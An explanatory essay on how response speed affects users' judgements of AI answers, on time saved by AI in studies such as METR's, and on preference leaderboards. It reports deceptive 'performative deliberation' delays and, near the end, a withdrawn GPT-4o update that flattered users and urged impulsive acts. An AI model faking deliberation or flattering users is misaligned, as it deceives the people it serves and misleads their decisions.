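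In one experiment, 118 people used an instant site and a slow site that returned identical flights, and then chose between the sites. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60.

Waiting alone therefore made the site less appealing. A further experiment, which measured perceived value on a seven-point scale, found the same pattern. An instant result scored 4.76, a 30-second wait with only a progress bar scored 3.82, and the same wait with the running list scored 5.13. People who saw the list thought the site had tried harder for them and felt more grateful, and Buell and Norton argue that this gratitude raised the ratings. Whether people could see the site's work mattered more than how much work it did, since searching 36 sites instead of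 three made no significant difference to perceived value.

This explanation only partly fits the chatbot experiment, where people saw no work and still rated the slower answers as more thoughtful. Some of them evidently assumed that the AI was thinking during the wait, which may be easier to believe of a chatbot than of a travel site.

People can also see slowness as a fault in a machine. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In a typical study, participants read that a colleague or a statistical program had made a prediction either "immediately" or "after a long pause", and then rated how accurate they thought the prediction was.

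In the study that looked for the reason, 486 people rated sales forecasts from 1 to 7. A colleague's forecast scored 3.34 when fast and 4.85 when slow, while a program's scored 4.91 when fast and 4.69 when slow. Participants thought slow forecasts had taken more effort in both cases, but effort raised perceived accuracy only for the colleague's. About 81% considered forecasting difficult for a person and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm, so taking a long time made the colleague seem careful but not the program.

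If that is right, people should forgive a slow program when its task is hard. Efendić et al. tested this in two smaller experiments by varying the amount of information available for each prediction. With only one or two facts available, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. With nine or ten, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one experiment and about as accurate in the other. These results combine judgements of human colleagues and programs, and only about 50 people in each experiment judged programs, so they offer modest support for applying the idea to AI.

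The penalty for slowness also grew with experience. In another study, 236 people rated a program's predictions for 12 football matches, each reading about either fast predictions or slow ones. Slow predictions scored 0.44 points lower than fast ones on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last. All these participants read about delays without sitting through them, so the growing penalty did not come from boredom. People who had to wait might have rated slow predictions even lower.

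Both explanations can be right under different conditions. People are more likely to read a wait as effort if they think the task is hard for a machine, especially if they can see the work or have no faster answer to compare it with. If the task seems easy or the wait is unexplained, they are more likely to read it as a fault, and they may become less forgiving with practice. Tan and colleagues expect that people who get used to faster models may stop treating quick answers as shallow. Their participants sent only about six prompts each, which left little time for attitudes to change.

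People who wait a minute for advice on a difficult letter might therefore credit the model with taking care, but those who wait as long for twelve names in alphabetical order probably will not. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments varied both delay and difficulty with a working chatbot. The experiment that came closest compared creation with advice and found no sign that delay affected ratings differently between the two.

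People who use reasoning models also have some reason to link a longer wait to a better answer, since reasoning improves accuracy on hard questions. A delay caused by a busy server or a poor connection does not improve the answer, but it can look the same to the user.

### Adding a delay on purpose

If a pause makes the same answer seem more thoughtful, a company could improve its ratings by adding one. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow", and that this raised ethical questions. Yet the paper Tan co-wrote suggests that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately pace the tools' responses. Kim and colleagues recommend moderate delays when a bot responds to a complaint.

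In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić proposes that managers adjust the response time of prediction software so that their staff trust it more. Efendić argues that algorithms tend to predict more accurately than people, so extra trust would lead to better decisions. This holds only when the software is accurate, because the same adjustment would also make people trust an inaccurate program more.

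A pause can mislead users even though it contains no false statement. Tan and colleagues cite a classification of deceptive designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slowed output imitates thought. Users cannot check how long the model needed. Labelling an artificial delay "thinking" would make the deception plainer, because the model would already have finished its answer. A display of work, like the travel site's running list, is honest only if the system is doing that work.

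Designers sometimes defend deception that benefits the user, and here the benefit would be time to reflect. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) question whether fast responses are the right goal when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to grant parole. Tan and colleagues cite that work as evidence that well-framed delays can help people tell correct advice from incorrect. But in their own experiment, only five of the 140 people who described the effect of a delay said they used the time to think or plan.

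One way to separate the two purposes is to ask whether the pause would still work if users knew the reason for it. If a tool holds back its advice for ten seconds so that a doctor can form an opinion first, the pause still works when the doctor knows why it is there. A pause meant to make an answer seem more thoughtful would probably stop working once users learned that the answer had been ready all along. Such a pause is deceptive because it raises perceived quality without changing measured quality. It is less clear how much harm it does. In the chatbot experiment, longer delays raised ratings of thoughtfulness but did not significantly raise trust, and the researchers did not measure whether people relied on the answers more.

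Tan and colleagues recommend telling users when a product's timing is meant to influence them, or giving them control over it. They also warn that even short artificial waits could be risky in urgent settings such as healthcare. In ordinary use, such waits slow people down. If a company stretched a two-second wait to nine seconds, someone who takes ten seconds to judge each version of a wedding invitation would get through 31 versions in ten minutes instead of 50.

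## Time to a usable answer, as people feel it and as measured

A two-second answer saves no time if it is wrong and the user has to ask again. Someone trying out wordings for an invitation learns a little from every attempt, but an incorrect guest list is useless to someone who needs a correct one. For that second person, the time that matters runs from the first prompt to the first right answer, including failed attempts. People are poor at judging how much of that time AI saves, both on small tasks like adding two numbers and on professional programming.

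### From one try to a correct answer

Suppose a user spends *r* seconds writing a prompt, *w* seconds waiting and *c* seconds checking the answer, which has a probability *p* of being right. If it is wrong, the user notices and starts again. Everyone pays for the first try, and a share 1 − *p* of users then face the same expected time as they did at the start. The expected time *T* is therefore

*T* = (*r* + *w* + *c*) + (1 − *p*)*T*,

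which rearranges to

*T* = (*r* + *w* + *c*) / *p*.

A model that is right half the time needs two tries on average to get a correct answer, and one that is right a fifth of the time needs five. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calculates the average cost of a correct answer in the same way, dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate, so the cost is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

People may well spend longer puzzling over a wrong answer than accepting a right one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proves that the formula still works when failures take longer than successes, using the average length of an attempt. In its example, one attempt in four succeeds, a success takes four units of work and a failure takes ten. The average attempt therefore takes 8.5 units, and the expected total is 34 units.

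The formula also requires that users notice every error and that each try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The two tasks below meet these conditions and use invented figures.

| Task and model | Prompting | Waiting | Checking | Success rate | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, fast model | 20 s | 3 s | 15 s | 80% | 47.5 s |
| Easy task, slow model | 20 s | 60 s | 15 s | 95% | 100 s |
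| Hard task, fast model | 20 s | 3 s | 120 s | 20% | 715 s |
| Hard task, slow model | 20 s | 60 s | 120 s | 80% | 250 s |

On the easy task, the fast model takes less than half as long as the slow one, although it fails four times as often. On the hard task, it takes almost three times as long as the slow one. Its user never waits more than three seconds for an answer but spends an average of ten minutes checking answers, including eight minutes on wrong ones.

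The two models take equally long when the ratio of their success rates equals the ratio of their times per try:

*p*(fast) / *p*(slow) = (*r* + *w*(fast) + *c*) / (*r* + *w*(slow) + *c*).

For the easy task this ratio is 38/95, or 0.40. If the slow model is right 95% of the time, the fast one saves time as long as it is right more than 38% of the time. For the hard task the ratio is 143/200, or 0.715. The slow model is right 80% of the time, so the fast one saves time if it is right more than about 57% of the time. If checking took ten minutes, the ratio would be 0.92, and a fast model that was only slightly less accurate could take longer overall.

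A user who can retry without rewriting the prompt spends time on prompting only once. That lowers the times for the hard task to 635 and 245 seconds, which hardly changes the comparison.

Waiting times also vary widely around the average. With the slow model, 96% of users would have a right answer to the hard task within two tries. With the fast model, about a third would still have none after five tries, or nearly 12 minutes, and many people would give up before then. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, allows for this by assuming that users stop after four attempts. With that limit, 41% of the fast model's users would be left without a right answer to the hard task. The paper also charges for the 20 seconds a person spends inspecting each image, about 28 cents at its rate of $50 an hour.

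### When trying again does not help

Some failures repeat when the same task is tried again, as most did in the car wash test. Assistants A and B each sort 80% of guest lists correctly. Assistant B can fail on any list, so retrying can help, and with the figures for the easy task its user needs 47.5 seconds per list on average. Assistant A always fails on the same lists, so its user gets eight lists in ten in 38 seconds each but can never get the other two by retrying.

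After a repeated failure, the user has to change the prompt, change the model or do the work by hand. If assistant A's user switches to the slow model after one failure, the average time per list is 38 + 0.2 × 100 = 58 seconds, provided the slow model does no worse on the two awkward lists than on the others. That is still less than the 100 seconds it takes to use the slow model from the start.

Most models fall between these extremes, with a good chance of success on some tasks and a poor one on others. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows why retries then become less and less productive. Suppose half of all tasks have a 90% chance of success per try and the other half have a 10% chance. The first try completes most of the easier tasks, so nine out of ten remaining tasks are harder ones, and the second try succeeds only 18% of the time. Someone who kept going until every task was right would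 need 5.6 tries per task on average, almost three times the two tries suggested by the average success rate of 50%. Anyone using the formula therefore needs a separate success rate for each kind of task.

Huang measured the effect with OpenHands, a coding agent, running on the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The agent had attempted each of 500 programming tasks four times, and Huang used those records to work out what would have happened if it had stopped at the first success.

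| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Cost of each additional completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $10.14 |

If every task had a 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have completed 97% of them within four attempts. It completed only 70%, so most of its failures were on tasks it was unlikely to complete however often it tried. Across 12 other set-ups of coding agents and models, allowing four attempts instead of one typically raised the cost per completed task by 77%.

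In Huang's analysis, each new attempt starts from the original prompt, with no information about what went wrong. People can usually improve on this by pointing out the mistake or adding a missing detail, though this adds to the prompting time.

### Errors that nobody notices

Dropping the other assumption changes the comparison more. If users miss a share *u* of wrong answers, they accept an answer with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*u* on each try, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

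(1 − *p*)*u* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

The next table uses the same invented tasks and assumes that half the errors go unnoticed. In practice, the unnoticed share depends on how much people trust the model and whether they can judge the answer.

| Task and model | Time until the user accepts an answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, fast model | 42 s | 11% |
| Easy task, slow model | 97 s | 2.6% |
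| Hard task, fast model | 238 s | 67% |
| Hard task, slow model | 222 s | 11% |

All the times are shorter than before, because users stop as soon as they think they have a right answer. The time falls most for the least accurate model. On the hard task, the fast model's time falls from 715 seconds to 238, close to the slow model's. A user who judged the two models by how long they took would think they were about equally good, although two thirds of the answers the user accepted from the fast model were wrong.

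On the easy task, the fast model still gets an accepted answer 55 seconds sooner, but its accepted answers are wrong 8.5 percentage points more often. Dividing 55 seconds by 0.085 gives about 11 minutes, so the fast model saves time overall if an unnoticed error takes less than that to fix later. A misplaced surname takes a few seconds to fix while the seating plan is still on the screen, but it could easily take more than 11 minutes once someone has printed the plan and put it on the wall.

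### What people expected AI to save

The formula also leaves out people's option to do the task themselves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, published in May 2026, Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked whether AI saves time on tasks that take less than five minutes without it. They ran three studies of GPT-4o with a total of 2,691 American adults.

The 24 tasks came in pairs, one easy and one harder. In one pair, the easy task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers. Another pair involved finding a spelling error, either in a sentence or in a 134-word passage. Other tasks included naming Olympic medallists and writing a thank-you message. In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them alone and with help from either AI or another person. Another 1,001 people did four tasks each, some alone and some with a chatbot on the same page, while a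 hidden timer ran.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all tasks | 97.1 s | 41.4 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual, all tasks | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Actual, easy versions | 60.2 s | 70.2 s | −10.0 s |

People predicted their own unaided time well, but they expected the AI-assisted work to take half as long as it did. They were 7.5 seconds faster with AI overall, a difference small enough to be chance, and ten seconds slower with it on the easy versions. They expected help from a highly intelligent person to save them only about 11 seconds.

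The averages combine large gains and losses. AI saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review, 81 seconds on rewriting a long text and 31 seconds on adding seven numbers. It added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make, and 31 seconds to naming one Olympic medallist. On tasks like these last two, a person who knows the answer can type it faster than they can ask the AI.

The experiment's design affected the size of the saving. People working with AI had to send at least one prompt, even to add 27 and 56. People working alone could not copy and paste, which probably slowed them down when rewriting a text. Yu and colleagues also left out wrong and careless answers, so their times are not times to a correct answer as the formula defines it. This makes little difference, because they excluded only 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% from those with AI. Dividing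 each average time by its success rate would raise the saving from 7.5 seconds to about ten.

### How much of the time is waiting

A faster model can save people at most the time they spend waiting for it. Yu and colleagues divide the AI-assisted time into prompting, generating the response, and reading and using it. They report 48.7 seconds for prompting and 37.6 for reading, but give no separate figure for generation. The two figures add up to the whole 86 seconds, so one of them presumably includes generation.

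*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, does report a generation time. It used similar tasks and the same model with 1,237 people, and generation took 2.89 seconds on average, counting only the wait for the last response in a conversation. Earlier waits appear to count as prompting time, but more than 70% of the conversations had only one prompt, so the total wait can't have been much longer.

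If the wait in the larger study was similar, a model that answered instantly would have cut about three seconds from the 86-second average for all tasks. The easy versions would have taken about 67 seconds instead of 70, still longer than working alone. A model that took a minute to answer would have raised the average for all tasks to about 143 seconds, about 50% longer than working without AI. On simple tasks, then, a model much faster than GPT-4o would save people almost no time, although a slow one would add a lot.

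People could save more time by writing less. Those who pasted the instructions into the chatbot finished in 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own prompts, though the people who pasted may also have been less careful in other ways. Shorter answers could help too, and on one task in the companion paper they could have saved more time than a faster model. The task asked people to build a logical argument on the pattern of another, and GPT-4o often replied with long explanations full of symbols. People spent almost two minutes longer on its response than on their prompts. They had expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it than working alone.

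### Why AI feels quicker

Work with AI may feel quicker because it is easier. After each task, people rated their effort on five seven-point scales covering things like mental demand and stress. In the larger study, the average rating was 2.36 for people who worked alone and 1.74 for those who used AI. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. Someone could reasonably prefer 70 seconds of easy work with AI to 60 seconds of harder work alone, but they would probably say they use AI because it is faster.

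The benefit was less clear in another of the three studies, where 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. On the tasks where they used it, they took about as long as on the others and reported slightly more effort (2.11 compared with 1.99). They may have turned to AI for the tasks they found harder, so this doesn't show that using it increased the effort.

They also used AI more often than people predict. Participants with the chatbot used it for 38% of the easy versions, while a separate group said they would use it for 20%. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. The chatbot was unusually convenient because it sat directly below the answer box. One participant in a later study said they used AI "because it was there."

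In that later study of 592 people, experience did not correct the mistake. Those who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had to work alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone had been faster. The study lasted only a few minutes, though, and people who use AI every day could learn more from experience.

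### Programmers who were slower than they thought

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the time AI saves comes from a randomised trial of professional programmers that METR ran between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly useful as a measurement of the gap between how long work feels and how long it takes.

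Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

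The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on how long their work took. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never sees the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks on which AI was allowed, developers spent about 4% of the time waiting for AI output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. With no waiting at all, the tasks would still have taken roughly 14% longer than without AI. That estimate excludes any effect of waiting on attention, which could be considerable. One developer spent the waits on Twitter, and recordings with AI also contained more idle time than recordings without it.

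Low reliability probably slowed developers more than latency did. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One reported wasting at least an hour on a task before discarding all the AI's code and doing the task by hand. In the formula, *p* was low and *c* was high, so a shorter *w* could not have helped much. Becker and colleagues list low reliability as a likely cause of the slowdown but consider the effect of waiting unclear.

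The paper also warns against generalising from its results, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, old and had strict quality standards. AI might have saved a newcomer a lot of time on the same code.

### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) why they did not trust the trial's results.

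The raw figures suggest that AI saved time. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the researchers worried more about who and what was missing from the data.

Measuring how much time AI saves requires developers to do some tasks without it, and they increasingly refused. Some would not join METR's trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

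The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most, so the figures likely understate the time saved. Some tasks were missing from the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

Agents also make task time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another until the agent finishes has no obvious way to record how long the first task took. The time until the result is ready used to be nearly the same as the time the developer spent on it, but with agents the two can differ by hours.

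METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It based this conclusion mainly on conversations with the developers, whose own estimates had been wrong in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers by deliberately assuming large gains for them. This gave a speedup of 20%, which the paper does not present as a best guess.

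### Measurements since then

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up have kept rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For questions about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the difference is that AI makes some unimportant jobs so quick that people start doing them. A researcher might build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display wouldn't have been worth a week's work.

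METR doubts that even the estimates of value are accurate. It looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

By late November METR had tried a design that avoids the problem of missing tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants worked on making the same model-training program run faster, and they were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

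This pilot study is good evidence that a better model can save people a lot of time on a long, difficult task. But it tested only one task and had no group working without AI. It also measured active human work rather than total elapsed time, so it can't show whether people would have finished sooner with a faster, weaker model.

METR has also studied a whole company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup is not comparable with the figures from the trials, because a company's rate of progress depends on much besides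 how long each person takes over a task.

Records from other companies suggest that checking takes up some of the time AI saves. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' output of software did not rise by as much. With agents, the delay was in code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If an agent saves a developer an hour but adds 40 minutes to the review, the firm gains only 20 minutes, even though the developer will remember saving an hour.

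## What user ratings and benchmark scores each miss

People who misjudge how long a task took may also misjudge how good the answer was. Developers still collect millions of these judgements because a vote takes seconds and works even for requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan. Benchmarks score answers against a key or a set of tests, so they don't depend on a voter's opinion, but they cover only the tasks someone chose to include.

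### How votes become a ranking

A preference leaderboard ranks models based on which of two answers people like better. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the method and announces the release of 100,000 votes.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site names the models only after the visitor votes, so the models' reputations cannot affect the choice. At least in the early years, visitors could also vote for a tie or say that both answers were bad.

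The operators then give each model a rating, choosing the numbers that best predict the votes. On the usual scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. If A has 1,100 points and B has 1,000, *P* is 0.64, so A should win 64 votes out of 100. Only the difference counts. A high rating means that voters preferred a model's answers to those of its rivals, not that the answers were right.

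Gaps between models are often smaller than their ranks suggest. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, which the data company built into its own chat application. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first of 13 models, 120 points ahead of o4-mini in last place. On the usual scale, o4-mini would win one vote in three against GPT-5 Chat.

Leaderboards also differ in whether voters experience each model's real speed. Scale AI's voters do, because it streams both answers as the models produce them. Arena's instructions cover how to compare the answers but apparently not whether each one appears at the model's own pace. Either way, a careful voter has to wait for the slower answer before comparing the two, so they get little of the benefit of a fast model.

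### Votes for length, formatting and waiting

In August 2024 the small GPT-4o mini ranked level with much larger models on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed this partly to writing style, because voters favoured longer answers and, to a lesser extent, answers with headings, lists and bold text.

Style control is a statistical adjustment for this. LMSYS added the differences in style to the calculation that predicts each vote:

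*P* = σ(*β*(A) − *β*(B) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …).

Here *β* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* is the weight of that difference. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes those wins to length rather than to the model.

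For length, *z* starts as the difference in tokens divided by the total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled the style differences to make their weights comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of length on this scale would give an answer a 56% chance of winning, compared with 50.5% for one extra unit of bold text.

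The adjustment changed the ranking considerably:

| Model, August 2024 | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, the three models from their makers' smaller or faster lines all fell, and the two larger Claude models rose. Some of the small models' apparent quality in 2024 therefore came from presentation. Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case style control underrates the model. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

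Scale AI's voters also preferred longer responses. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Responses that took longer to load also won more votes. Scale AI suggests that people subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, as some participants did in the chatbot experiment with artificial delays. But Scale AI didn't assign these delays at random, and a model that takes longer than usual may have reasoned more and produced a better answer. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning from second place to seventh, and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to third.

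Voters' preference for detail can do harm because they don't reliably notice mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' judgments, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

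### Private tests before release

Companies can also test models on a leaderboard before releasing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that this had distorted Chatbot Arena, which by then had collected over three million votes. A few companies could privately test several variants of a model, 27 in one case, and publish only the best score.

The objection is that a company can get a higher score by luck if it enters several versions of a model and picks the best. If it enters ten identical copies, their scores will differ a little because different people vote on them, and the highest score will probably be too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of ten variants added about 100 points.

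LMArena rejected that figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the real site. Its own analysis estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. An 11-point gain would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52%, compared with 64% for a 100-point gain.

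The size of the gain depends on how noisy the scores are. LMArena cites one model with a score of 1,069, give or take 27. If that is a 95% interval, the luckiest of ten identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. That is well below 100 points, but enough to change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one is a real improvement, as LMArena says, but only in the sense that voters like it more, which could be because it writes longer answers.

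Singh and colleagues also objected to how often the site showed each company's models and how it retired old ones. The Decoder reported their finding that Google's and OpenAI's models appeared most, at maximum rates above 34%, which gave those companies more data on what voters like. Of 243 models, 205 had disappeared from the site without explanation. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also disputed the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, putting the share at 40.9% and saying the critics had left out models such as Llama and Gemma.

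LMArena did change some rules. It said that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it also promises a public list of models retired from 15 June 2025. Companies still test unreleased models privately under codenames, and LMArena publishes a score only for a variant that the company goes on to release.

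### Preferences and performance in programming

To find out whether people prefer the models that help them most, researchers have to measure preference and helpfulness on the same work. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 243 people, mostly computing students, who had 35 minutes to solve short programming problems. Some worked alone, and the others used one of several models, all now obsolete, either as an autocomplete tool or in a chat window.

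People working alone took an average of 400 seconds per problem.

| Model | Change in time per problem | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 s | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 s | – | 6.9 |

CodeLlama-34b appears to have saved people over a minute per problem, yet they rated it below the smaller model, which saved no time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not match performance. That conclusion depends heavily on CodeLlama-34b, since GPT-3.5 did well on every measure. Each combination of model and tool also had only about 25 to 35 users, and only GPT-3.5's time savings were statistically significant.

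Slowness may be one reason people disliked CodeLlama-34b. Its chat version took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. Six of its users asked for faster responses, compared with two for CodeLlama-7b and one for GPT-3.5. One said it was sometimes quicker to rely on memory, even when unsure it would work. The extra five seconds had no significant effect on users' performance. Users of the autocomplete version complained more about suggestions that ignored the surrounding code, so latency cannot explain all of the low ratings.

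The study also found that people worked faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, but the time saved was not proportional to the score. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, and its users finished problems 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, and the margin of error included no gain. GPT-4o users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5 users.

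The type of task may explain some of this. AI seemed to cut the time for reorganising data by 26%, but it added 11% to the time for algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval itself. The model can do little to reduce the time a person spends understanding the problem and checking the code. A better model can save more time on longer work, as in METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6.

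*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the voting into developers' ordinary work. An add-on for a popular code editor showed suggestions from two different models at once and counted a vote when the developer accepted one. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

The resulting ranking partly agreed with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation). Its correlations with three coding benchmarks were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15. Each comparison included at most ten models, so these figures are too imprecise to show that benchmarks are useless. The pattern by size is more informative, with smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tending to rank higher on the benchmarks than among developers. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' emphasis on competition-style algorithm problems, which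 made up only 18% of what developers were doing.

Developers were less likely to accept either suggestion in a pair the longer the pair took to arrive. The add-on held back the faster suggestion until the slower one was ready, so the votes cannot show whether speed would have changed which model won. The drop in acceptance fits the complaints about CodeLlama-34b but differs from Scale AI's finding that slower answers won more votes. A developer can keep typing when a suggestion is late, whereas someone in a chat window usually has to wait and may expect a better answer as a result.

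### A flattering model that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well with the users who tried it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual benchmarks and gave the new version to a small number of users. The benchmark results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

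User ratings had also shaped the model itself, because one change in the update rewarded it during training for responses like those that had earned a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time. If someone who is angry at work asks whether to resign and the model says yes, they may like the answer that evening and regret it by the end of the month.

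The benchmarks missed the problem because none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured flattery, so a model could become much more flattering without scoring lower. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

When users complain that a model has got worse, their standards may have changed rather than the model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models with fixed versions, so that users repeatedly compared the same pairs.

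For the same pair of models, the share of votes in which voters rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters' choices between the two models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

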